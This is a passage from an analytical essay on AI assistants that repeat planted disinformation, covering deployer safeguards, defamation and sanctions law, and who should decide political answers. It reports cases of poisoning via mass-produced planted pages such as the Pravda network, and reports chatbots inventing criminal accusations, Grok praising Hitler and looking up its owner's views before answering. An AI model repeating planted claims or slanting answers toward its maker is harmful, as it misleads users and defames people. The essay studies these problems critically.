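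Developers could also pool what they know about campaigns. DFRLab's *The Pravda Network* is a public dashboard, updated hourly, that tracks the sites Check First has detected. A company could use such a list to find new sites soon after they appear, without waiting for its users to encounter them. The companies probably have the best information to share, since they can see which planted pages their assistants retrieve.

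### What a deployer can do without controlling the model

A newspaper, ministry or university that builds a service on another company's model can't filter the training data or retrain the model. It still has several options:

| Stage | Only the developer or search company | Any deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Filter pages, remove copies, add fact-checks | Compare models on its own subjects and languages before choosing one |
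| Search | Change the index or enforce spam rules | Use a vetted collection, or filter and group results where the search tool allows it |
| Answer | Train the model to challenge false premises | Write standing instructions, or have a second model check the sources |
| After release | Retrain or edit the model | Record which sources it cites, repeat audits, take corrections |

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually good evidence about these options. Before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming EU accession talks, the researchers tested a university service that used Google's Gemini models to answer questions about the EU. They asked it 287 questions twice, once with access only to its own archive of expert articles and once with open web search. Five reviewers with a background in EU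 affairs assessed the answers.

Reviewers judged that web search answered the question 91.5% of the time and the archive only 48.5%. But they flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web answers they examined. They flagged a source in only 6% of the archive answers, always for being out of date, though they had no option to mark an archive article as untrustworthy. The archive dated from 2011 to 2013, and when it lacked the information, the model usually reported this instead of making up an answer. When the archive covered a question, the model's answers were about as accurate as those from the web. A deployer with an outdated archive might do best to update it and use web search only to fill the gaps, with a notice that those answers rely on unvetted pages.

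Instructing the assistant to prefer trusted sites was the cheapest defence, but it did little. In a separate test, adding a list of such sites to the prompt raised their share of citations only from 12% to 21%. Web answers with a flagged source were about as well written as the others, so a deployer that reviews only writing quality would miss much of the problem. Einarsson and colleagues suggest having a second model check each cited page against written criteria, which would add to the cost of every question.

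A deployer also has to test the exact system it plans to release. The Icelandic service never cited the national broadcaster, RÚV, in its 287 web answers. When the researchers ran the same questions through the same model and search tool a few days apart but asked for the citations in a structured list, RÚV appeared 50 times.

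## Who is legally responsible for what a system repeats?

A deployer that tests its system carefully will still publish some false answers. Suppose a foreign campaign posts an article on a free blogging platform three weeks before a mayoral election. The article falsely accuses a candidate, Maria Keller, of taking a bribe from a builder, and a search engine indexes it. The local newspaper offers an election chatbot built on another company's model. When a reader asks about Keller's record, the chatbot finds the article and answers that she took the bribe. The reader then posts the answer in a neighbourhood group.

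| Party | What it knew | What it could have prevented | What the law can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | That the accusation was false | Everything | Liable in most countries, but often anonymous or abroad |
| Blogging platform | Nothing until somebody complained | The original page, but not copies elsewhere | Protected in the US; in the EU, at risk if it knowingly leaves illegal content online |
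| Search engine | Perhaps that the page looked like spam | The page's appearance in searches | For ordinary links, protected in the US and liable in Germany only after notice of an obvious violation |
| Developer | That its model sometimes repeats false claims, but not this one | The model's readiness to accept an unsupported accusation | Unsettled |
| Newspaper | Who Keller was, and which sources its chatbot could search | The answer, by restricting sources or topics | Probably liable in Germany; less clear in the US |
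| Reader | Only what the chatbot had answered | One more post | Liable in many countries, but probably protected online in the US |

Only the campaign's operators knew the accusation was false, and they are the hardest to take to court. The legal position of most of the others changes once Keller tells them it is false.

### Does Section 230 protect generated text?

Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects blogging platforms, and search engines when they list links. But anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider, and a chatbot composes its own sentences. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content.

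Their view is easiest to accept when a model has invented an accusation, because nobody else provided it. Keller's case is harder, since the campaign wrote the accusation and the chatbot restated it. American courts often ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. If the chatbot had answered that an anonymous blog accuses Keller of bribery, the developer could reasonably compare the answer to a search result. Dropping the attribution hides how weak the source is, which looks more like a material contribution.

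The newspaper could also claim protection by arguing that the developer's model provided the text. Section 230 covers users as well as services, so it would probably protect the reader who posted the answer too. If courts accepted both the newspaper's argument and the developer's comparison with search, Keller could sue only the campaign.

### What the American cases decided about fault

If Section 230 does not apply, Keller still has to prove fault. As a candidate she is a public figure, so she must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is a company, she must prove this about the people responsible for the publication. A private plaintiff usually needs to prove only negligence.

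*Walters v. OpenAI* arose after a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and it wrongly said that Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The court also relied on the warnings ChatGPT displayed and on the lack of evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this answer would probably be false. Walters argued that OpenAI knew its product could make things up, but the court found that this general knowledge was not enough. By the same reasoning, a developer that had never heard of the accusation against Keller would probably not be at fault.

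The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has a stronger argument about notice. He is suing Google over 22 statements that its AI allegedly produced between August and October 2025, including false accusations of sexual assault. He had written to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August, before any of the statements appeared. On 24 July 2026, the Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). She found it possible that the letters had identified the false statements and reached the people responsible, who then did nothing.

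The ruling does not establish that Google was at fault. Under Delaware law, a claim survives at this stage if it could succeed, and the judge had to draw reasonable inferences in Starbuck's favour. Some of the allegations look weak as evidence. Google's AI itself supplied the figure of 2,843,917 users who had received false statements about Starbuck and the "admission" that Google had engineered it to be biased, and a model that invents criminal records is not a reliable source on its own design. Google also pointed to its disclaimers, but Adams could not yet tell which users had seen them. Google's motion did not rely on Section 230, and the company assumed for the purposes of the motion that an AI's output can be defamatory.

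Starbuck had earlier sued Meta because its chatbot falsely said he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he later dropped that case. He and Meta had settled in August 2025, so no court decided who was at fault.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google because an AI answer wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Google said it had "acted quickly to fix it", but PPC Land reports that a search still produced the claim in November 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court. According to Mealey's *Google’s Removal Of AI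 Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026), the ruling was procedural and did not decide fault. If the courts treat Wolf River as a private company, its case could test how much care Google has to take with its answers. That question matters more to ordinary people than the question of actual malice.

For Keller, the lesson from *Walters* and *Starbuck* is to send the newspaper and the developer a specific notice with evidence. If the chatbot then keeps repeating the accusation, she has a better argument that somebody acted recklessly. But Starbuck waited nine months after filing suit for even a preliminary ruling, and Keller has three weeks until the election.

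### Is a chatbot's answer the company's own statement?

Courts in Canada and Germany have first asked whether a chatbot's words count as the company's. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The German lawyer Bahr interprets the decision to mean that a company is fully liable for its chatbot's statements.

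That reading is broad for a small-claims decision, which does not bind other courts. The passenger had also lost money by relying on the answer. Keller did not rely on anything the newspaper's chatbot told her, and a voter who believed the accusation would have no financial loss to claim. Keller can use the decision mainly against the excuse that the chatbot acted on its own.

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany reached a similar result in a case about a cosmetic medical practice whose chatbot had misrepresented its doctors. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the practice's own conduct under competition law. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Canadian and German decisions as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. The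 German judgment was not final as of June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

A Hamburg order against xAI, the company behind Grok, is closer to Keller's situation because it concerned a false statement about somebody else. In August 2025 Grok posted on X that Campact, a German campaign group, got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money. The regional court, LG Hamburg (2025), ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim or risk a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court found that xAI had made the AI's statements its own by presenting them on its account. It also doubted that users would discount a claim because a machine wrote it, since Grok described its statements as based on facts.

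Because the claim about Campact's funding was damaging, xAI had to support it rather than Campact having to disprove it, and xAI submitted nothing. The same rule would help Keller, who would otherwise have to prove that she never took a bribe. But the court decided without a hearing, so it only lightly tested the arguments an AI company might make. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* adds that the court accepted jurisdiction because the post was in German and addressed German users, not merely because Germans could read it.

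### Why the Munich ruling fits planted claims less well

The Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), went further in May and held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, which had wrongly linked two publishers to subscription scams. The court treated the overviews as Google's own content, so Google could not use the protections that EU law gives to hosts and search engines.

PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* describes the three grounds. First, the overviews answered in their own words and structure, and began with "Yes". Second, they made claims that none of the cited pages contained. Third, the publishers could not sue the owners of those pages for statements the owners had never made, so they would have had little protection if Google were not directly liable.

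Only the first of these grounds clearly applies to Keller. The accusation against her does appear in the cited article, and in principle she can sue whoever wrote it. The court also thought that Google could check an overview against its sources, but here the accusation would pass that check. A court that wanted to protect her would have to rely more on how the chatbot worded its answer, or on the practical difficulty of suing an anonymous author abroad.

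The Munich court rejected Google's argument that users know they should check AI answers, a defence that might otherwise defeat her claim. Google repeated the argument in a later statement, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Under German press law, however, a casual reader may take a self-contained statement at face value. The result in *Walters* was different partly because the journalist in that case had seen the warnings and did not believe the answer.

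Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the German rulings as converging. He includes a 2025 Frankfurt decision that accepted liability for AI Overviews in principle but dismissed the case because the overview was not false. He concludes that a company using a generative system to address the public "now owns what that system says". That is probably too strong while appeals remain possible. In addition, the Hamburg and Munich courts ordered companies to stop repeating claims. German law allows such orders without proof of fault, but a claim for damages generally requires it, so these rulings do not answer the question in *Walters*.

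A court order to stop helps a candidate more than damages several years later, but it may still come after the vote. Campact got its order about seven weeks after Grok's post, and the Munich publishers got theirs nearly four months after their first letter to Google.

### Does citing RT break EU sanctions?

EU sanctions restrict content based on who published it, whether or not it is true. Regulation 833/2014, as amended in 2022, forbids operators to broadcast content from RT, Sputnik and other listed outlets, or to help others broadcast it. The ban covers distribution by any means, including the internet. In March 2022 the European Commission told Google that search results in the EU should not show links to RT and Sputnik or text from them.

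On that interpretation, a chatbot that gives European users a passage from RT with a link is probably breaking the rules. It is less clear whether a summary in the chatbot's own words counts as broadcasting RT's content. It would also be hard to justify applying the ban to an answer that cites RT only to show what Russia claimed, as newspapers often do. Maristany de las Casas asked the Commission to clarify how sanctions apply to chatbots that cite such outlets.

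A company is not liable under the regulation if it did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking the ban. RT's main web address gives ample cause for suspicion, but the addresses of mirror sites may not. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* found in April 2026 that many internet providers blocked rt.com, while a mirror site under another name remained available throughout the EU. Member states carry out the blocking, and not all do so consistently.

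The Pravda network makes the question harder still because its five main sources include RT, RIA Novosti and Lenta, which are under EU broadcasting bans, and TASS, which is not under EU sanctions, although its director is. Whether a chatbot may cite a Pravda page could therefore depend on where the network copied the article from. The EU has also sanctioned Tigerweb, the company behind the network, and Nilsson-Julien reports that chatbots cite the sanctioned Foundation to Battle Injustice. Such sanctions usually freeze the listed organisation's assets and forbid others to provide it with money or resources. Citing its page does not obviously count as providing resources, even if the link sends it visitors.

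None of this would help Keller, because the campaign posted its article on an ordinary blog. The sanctions could bar a chatbot from reproducing an accurate RT report, but they would not stop it from repeating the false accusation against her.

### Duties to manage risk in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must then assess and reduce systemic risks from ChatGPT, including risks to elections and public security.

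ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but people also use the chatbot without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway because it is related to search. If they are wrong, the DSA's duties might cover a claim that ChatGPT retrieves from a planted page but not the same claim if the model learned it in training.

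The designation also gives approved researchers a right to request data for studying systemic risks, which could help them estimate how often people ask about a campaign's subject. But the designation does not give Keller a ruling on whether she took a bribe. Regulators would judge the whole system more than any one answer, and OpenAI could carry out a good risk assessment and still publish the accusation.

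Search engines covered by the Digital Services Act do not automatically have legal protection for text they generate themselves. The Munich court denied Google that protection for AI Overviews, even though Google Search counts as a "very large online search engine" under the Act. OpenAI could therefore have to meet the Act's duties for search engines and still lack this protection.

The AI Act adds duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this group. These developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, which according to the Act's preamble include false content and harm to democratic processes, and must report serious incidents. A newspaper that only uses such a model does not have these duties. Keller could complain to a regulator, but LG München I held that the Act gave the publishers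 no claim of their own against Google.

### What product liability leaves out

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It explicitly covers software and AI systems, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data that they do not use for professional purposes.

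The directive does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss, so Keller could not claim under it if a chatbot's false answer made her lose the election and her income. If the accusation made her ill, she could try to claim for a psychological injury, but she would first have to show that the software was defective.

Holding an AI provider liable under the EU's new Product Liability Directive could be difficult because the directive treats software as a product, but not information. The EU's highest court made a similar distinction in 2021 under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A lawyer could argue that an AI system is different because a fault in the software produces the bad information, but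 that argument is weak if the software works as intended and accurately summarises a planted page.

The Commission had also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI when someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI statute, so Keller would rely on older laws there. English defamation law generally treats repeating an accusation like making it, so the newspaper would find it hard to blame the blog. Keller would have to show that the publication had caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to her reputation. A developer might argue that it was not the author, editor or publisher of the answer. If that were correct, the Defamation Act 2013 would let a court hear her claim against the developer only if it was not reasonably practicable to sue the author, editor or publisher. The newspaper is nearby and easy to sue,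 so the developer might avoid the claim.

Election law could be more useful. The Representation of the People Act 1983 forbids making false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect the result. If there is initial evidence that such a statement is false, a court can order someone to stop repeating it without waiting for a full trial. The campaign was clearly trying to affect the result, but a newspaper whose chatbot made a mistake probably was not. The newspaper would also have a defence if it reasonably believed the accusation.

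The Online Safety Act 2023 requires search services and platforms where users share content to deal with illegal material, and the regulator Ofcom has said that a chatbot that searches the web can count as a search service. Material is not illegal just because it is false, but the law treats foreign interference as a priority offence, and this can include a foreign power's use of deception to influence British politics. A service might therefore have to act against a state campaign even if no individual could sue.

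Britain's rules on Russian media are narrower than the EU's. They require social media companies, internet providers and app stores to take reasonable steps to block content from designated organisations. A stand-alone chatbot does not fit easily into any of those categories.

### A false account of a war

The law protects Keller's reputation, but if the newspaper's chatbot instead answered that Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv monastery, it is hard to see who could sue. Governments generally cannot bring defamation claims in American or English courts, and Ukraine's armed forces are too large a group for one soldier to claim that the answer was about him. A reader who believed the answer would have lost nothing that a court could easily value. Product liability would not help either, since the answer injured nobody and damaged no property.

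A standard test of negligence shows why this matters. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that checking accusations against candidates would cost the newspaper €2,000, and that without checks there is a 1% chance of a €500,000 loss. The expected loss is €5,000, which is more than the checks would cost, so skipping them would be careless. A court may recognise no loss from the false story about the monastery, in which case the test would never require a check, however many people read the story.

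Some laws partly fill this gap. A 2018 French law lets a judge order measures against false claims that threaten the fairness of a national election during the three months before the vote. The judge must decide within 48 hours, and the claims must be spreading deliberately, on a large scale, and by artificial or automated means. That description fits a network of planted websites quite well, but it less clearly fits a chatbot that answers one user at a time and does not aim to mislead anyone. The law also would not cover a false account of a war spread outside an election period.

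### Should the duty fall on developers, deployers or neither?

The best reason to put the duty on developers is that they can fix a problem for everyone at once. If 1,000 deployers each spent €2,000 training their chatbots to treat anonymous accusations as unreliable, the total would be €2 million, while the developer might achieve the same result with one change to the model. The Munich court held Google responsible on the related ground that Google had introduced the overviews and alone controlled the algorithms.

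A local newspaper that runs an election chatbot usually knows much more about a mayoral candidate than the developer of the underlying model. The newspaper can call the prosecutor's office to check a claim, and it can limit the chatbot to its own archive. It also chose to offer election answers under its own name. These are good reasons to make the deployer responsible for answers about named people. They are weaker when the deployer is a volunteer group using a model it cannot inspect, and such a group may have no money to pay damages. Holding only such deployers liable would also let a developer escape liability for selling a model that it knew accepted planted claims too easily.

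There is also a case for putting the duty on neither. The campaign told the lie, and companies facing large claims may stop answering questions about candidates altogether. A politician who did take a bribe could send the same letter as Keller, demanding that the chatbot stop mentioning it. If a company risks damages for keeping an accusation but nothing for removing it, it will tend to remove true accusations as well. The American rule on actual malice exists partly to protect reporting from such pressure.

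I think these objections support a limited duty rather than none. Blaming the campaign does not help Keller if nobody can find the people behind it, and she has no control over which pages the chatbot searches. A reasonable rule would require the newspaper to investigate a specific complaint and correct the answer if the evidence does not support the accusation. The developer would have to act when the same fault appeared across many services. A company that had checked a complaint properly and kept a well-supported accusation would have a defence, so it would have less incentive to remove everything people complained about.

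This rule would not work as well for the monastery, because either government might complain and no one has brought a claim to court. If developers were required to test for planted stories and publish the results, a judge would not have to rule on each account of the war. Someone would still have to decide which answers count as errors.

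## Who should decide what a system says in a political dispute?

Somebody has to decide that the story about the Kyiv monastery is false before a filter can remove it or an auditor can count it as an error. That decision is now fairly easy, but it is much harder to decide how a chatbot should answer someone who asks whether Crimea is Russian. People who disagree about who should decide are often thinking of different kinds of question.

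### Three kinds of dispute

| Kind of dispute | Example | An accurate and fair answer |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Did Russian troops kill civilians in Bucha? | Yes, with the main evidence. Russia's denial appears as a denial, not as an equally likely account. |
| Fact still uncertain | Who hit the Kyiv monastery? (asked on the first morning) | Nobody has established this yet. Each government's claim appears under its name, with a note on what evidence could settle the matter. |
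| Difference of value or description | Is Crimea part of Russia or Ukraine? | Russia has controlled it since 2014 and claims it as its own, while most governments regard it as Ukrainian. |

"Accounts differ" was the right answer to the monastery question on the first morning. Drone fragments and eyewitness footage then settled the question, so an assistant that still gave that answer months later would be wrong.

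Disputes over what to call something often involve settled facts. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) states that Claude should prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones where possible. Russia's government, for example, calls its invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation". Calling it "the conflict" sounds neutral but omits the undisputed fact that Russia invaded Ukraine. A fairer answer would call it an invasion and attribute the official term to Russia.

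Much of the struggle is over whether a question is settled, because disinformation campaigns gain when people doubt established facts, while a censor can shut down debate by declaring an open question settled. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok expressed scepticism about the established figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, on the grounds that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

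### Developers and their owners

Developers can apply one set of rules to a whole product and publish them for everyone to criticise. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model should answer factual questions from the best evidence, but on moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should give context without taking a stance. Fundamental violations of human rights are exceptions, so if a user asks whether slavery should be legal, the model should answer clearly that slavery is wrong.

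On topics with several perspectives, the model should give each one attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how much evidence supports it. These can conflict, since a claim that state television repeats every night may be widely accepted in one country with almost no evidence behind it. The rule on factual questions favours evidence, but for a territorial dispute it is unclear whose acceptance should count. OpenAI has kept revising the document, and its *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 update that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

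Anthropic measures even-handedness by giving a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political positions. Another model grades whether the two answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. In the 2025 test, which used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, the scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% and 96% for two newer models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6.

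This test suits disagreements about values, but it could mislead on settled facts. A model that argued equally well that Russian troops killed civilians in Bucha and that Ukraine staged the killings would score high, while a more accurate model would score lower. Anthropic asks for factual accuracy separately, and the 2025 test mostly covered American politics. The company also acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition.

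The strongest objection to leaving the decision with developers is that nobody outside the company chose the rules, and an owner can change them overnight. In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an xAI cofounder attributed this to an employee's unapproved change. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased.

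That month, after xAI had also told Grok to be "politically incorrect", the chatbot praised Adolf Hitler. xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction. According to The Decoder, the *New York Times* concluded that xAI had systematically pushed Grok's answers to the right, mostly through short instructions that were quick and cheap to change.

Many outlets are biased, so an instruction to expect bias in the media isn't absurd. But if a model distrusts a newspaper that publishes corrections as much as a website that only looks like a newspaper, it loses a useful way of telling them apart. Another of Grok's instructions was to use sources that represent all parties on contentious topics. That works well for a dispute over taxes, but in the dispute over the monastery it would guarantee that Russia's false account is included.

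### Deployers and users

The organisation that deploys a model may have good reasons to want its own rules. A political party's chatbot can present the party's case, as a leaflet does. Anthropic's standards on even-handedness apply to its own platforms, and businesses that build on Claude can configure it to reflect other values within Anthropic's usage policy.

The danger is that users may not know about those instructions. A chatbot on a local news site could favour one candidate without any sign of it, whereas a leaflet names the party that printed it. OpenAI also allows customisation, but its Model Spec forbids third parties to introduce into ChatGPT itself biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. This rule protects people who use ChatGPT directly more than those who use another company's service built on the same model.

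Users could also decide for themselves by choosing which sources an assistant relies on. This respects their independence and suits disputes over wording, since a user who wants Ukrainian place names can have them without misleading anyone. It works much less well for facts, such as a ballot deadline, which stay the same whichever sources a user chooses. Someone who already believes a campaign's story may choose the sites that spread it, and choosing sources doesn't help when none of them has covered the subject.

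### Governments

Elected governments can claim to act for the public as a whole, and they can compel companies to address problems they would otherwise ignore. However, governments are often parties to the dispute.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values". The same article forbids false and harmful information, as well as content that incites subversion or damages the country's image. A company therefore has a legal reason to suppress both invented stories about the Party and accurate ones that embarrass it. This may partly explain why DeepSeek's model was so favourable to China in the tests by Waight and colleagues.

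The American executive order of July 2025 on "woke AI" is much narrower, because it covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires those models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts. A government may reasonably set conditions for what it buys. The order also lets companies meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing their instructions and tests.

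But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so its definition of neutrality favors one side in an American political dispute. A company that sells the same model to everyone might also change its answers for every customer to keep one government contract.

It is hard to tell how much this kind of pressure has changed models so far. Fortune (2025) describes Anthropic as highlighting its neutrality while the administration intensified its campaign. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* goes further, arguing that lines about respecting traditional values move Claude towards current political demands. But Anthropic reports that it has trained models on such traits since early 2024, before Trump returned to office. The pressure may therefore explain the timing of the announcement better than the training itself.

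### Raters, fact-checkers and the NewsGuard case

Independent raters specialise in judging sources and can publish their methods. NewsGuard rates news sites on nine disclosed criteria, so a publisher with a low score can see which ones it was judged to have failed. But voters cannot remove a rater, and its judgments can be contentious even when its criteria are public. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, for example, classed Al Jazeera as propaganda but not the BBC, and many people would classify them differently.

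NewsGuard's dispute with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer protection agency, shows how vulnerable a rater can be. In November 2024, Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, accused the company of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. In May 2025, the agency demanded extensive records going back to 2018. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued the agency in February 2026.

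NewsGuard's complaint (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's *Moody* ruling that government has no business deciding "what counts as the right balance of private expression". The FTC denied that it was retaliating against protected speech. It dropped its demand for records in April, telling the court that settlements with three advertising companies had made the records unnecessary.

Those settlements stop the companies from directing clients' advertising according to views about news outlets' accuracy or journalistic standards, unless a client explicitly asks. Omnicom, another large advertising company, had already accepted a similar condition to get a merger approved. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* reports that the condition was not in the first draft and that the FTC added it after Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low NewsGuard score, asked for NewsGuard to be covered.

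The FTC's concern about boycotts has some merit. If a few large agencies all followed one rater's list, a low score could cost an outlet much of its income. But R Street points out that the FTC never specified what law NewsGuard had allegedly broken. The restrictions also matter to AI developers that buy NewsGuard's ratings, because the company may have less money to produce them.

### Courts

Courts hear evidence from both sides and explain their decisions, and the losing side can usually appeal. Courts can also restrain governments. In a case similar to NewsGuard's, a federal judge blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, after finding that retaliation was the decisive reason for it. In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the judge's order during the appeal.

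NewsGuard has had less success. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC's restrictions in April 2026 because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, though the company may ask again. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeals judges also questioned the company's lawyer about the harm when they heard the case in October.

That was almost a year and a half after the FTC's first demand, which is far too slow for a chatbot answering questions about last night's strike. A court also can't act until somebody brings a legal claim, and a false account of a war may not give anyone grounds to sue. Courts are therefore better suited to deciding who may pressure a developer or rater than what an assistant should answer.

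### Censorship or whoever publishes most?

Opponents of official action against disinformation argue that it gives governments the power to censor. China's rules are the clearest example, since they list false information alongside criticism of the state. The NewsGuard case is less typical, because Ferguson presented himself as an opponent of censorship. Brendan Carr, who chairs the American communications regulator, similarly called NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel", while NewsGuard accuses the government of censoring it.

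The FTC put pressure on a rater by demanding records and using its power to approve mergers, neither of which required a law against disinformation. Refusing to pass new disinformation laws would therefore not remove the danger of such pressure. R Street wants Congress to take these tools away from regulators, and it supports a proposed JAWBONE Act that would give private speakers a legal remedy against official coercion.

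Supporters of intervention reply that leaving AI systems alone lets whoever publishes the most decide what those systems say. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, expects authoritarian governments to keep benefiting from their investments in state media. A government that pays for thousands of articles and closes independent newspapers can influence a model's answers without ordering an AI company to do anything.

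This reply is strongest for small languages and obscure subjects. It is weaker for the war in Ukraine as a whole, because models in Greene and Shapiro's audit rarely aligned with Russia's narratives despite the volume of Russian propaganda. It also doesn't follow that a government should choose the sources. Developers already filter and rank pages, so the realistic question is who should make those decisions.

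The number of people who make them matters too. Suppose that five assistants follow separate rules, and that each has an independent probability *e* of wrongly rejecting a particular true story. The chance that all five reject it is

*e*⁵.

If five assistants decide independently and each has a 10% chance of rejecting a particular true story, the chance that all five reject it is one in 100,000, compared with one in ten if a single authority decides for all of them. But if each assistant also has a 10% chance of accepting a particular false story, the chance that at least one accepts it is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Separate rules therefore make it much less likely that a true story disappears everywhere, but more likely that a false one appears somewhere.

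For political disputes this tradeoff is usually worthwhile, because a user can compare the assistants' answers and ask why they differ, which a single approved answer would not allow. The benefit shrinks if all five assistants rely on the same ratings or if their developers all fear the same regulator.

### Proposals that avoid ruling on truth

Some proposals would make manipulation harder without requiring anyone to decide which political claims are true. The simplest is to disclose the sources behind an answer and the system's instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for their models' behaviour. After unauthorised changes to Grok's standing instructions in 2025, xAI promised to publish those instructions.

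Published instructions may still not show why an answer is slanted. According to The Decoder, Grok 4 was found in July 2025 to look up Musk's opinions before answering some contentious questions, although its official instructions did not tell it to. xAI said that the model identified xAI as its maker and searched for Musk's or the company's views to match them (quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis.

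Citations have a similar gap, because an answer can draw on training or on pages it does not cite.

Outside audits test what a system does, whatever its instructions are. Greene and Shapiro want businesses and other organisations to fund independent tools that local researchers and journalists can use on subjects they know. They are working with Doublethink Lab to measure how often models repeated narratives linked to the Chinese Communist Party during Taiwan's election. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can also request data from the largest services.

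Anthropic has asked three outside groups, including The Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, to help it review how its models handle political conversations and free expression. This is useful, but reviewers a company invites are less independent than researchers with a legal right to data. Auditors also have to decide what counts as a failure, which requires some judgments about what is true. Publishing the questions, answers and scoring rules would let others check those decisions.

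Public reports on campaigns can name the operators, websites and methods without judging every article. French officials did this with the Pravda network, and DFRLab maintains a public list of the network's sites. Miller and colleagues want government, AI companies and civil society to work together against these campaigns. But governments have more reason to expose their adversaries' campaigns than their allies'. The public learned about Israel's contracts through American disclosure law and journalists. Exposure can also help a contractor convince clients that it is influential.

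Another approach is to forbid deceptive conduct regardless of content. Google's spam policies do this for mass-produced pages, and Anthropic forbids people to use Claude for deceptive political campaigns. Anthropic tested its models in simulated conversations where a user tried to run an influence operation step by step. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%, so some attempts would still succeed, and people running such operations can switch to another company's model.

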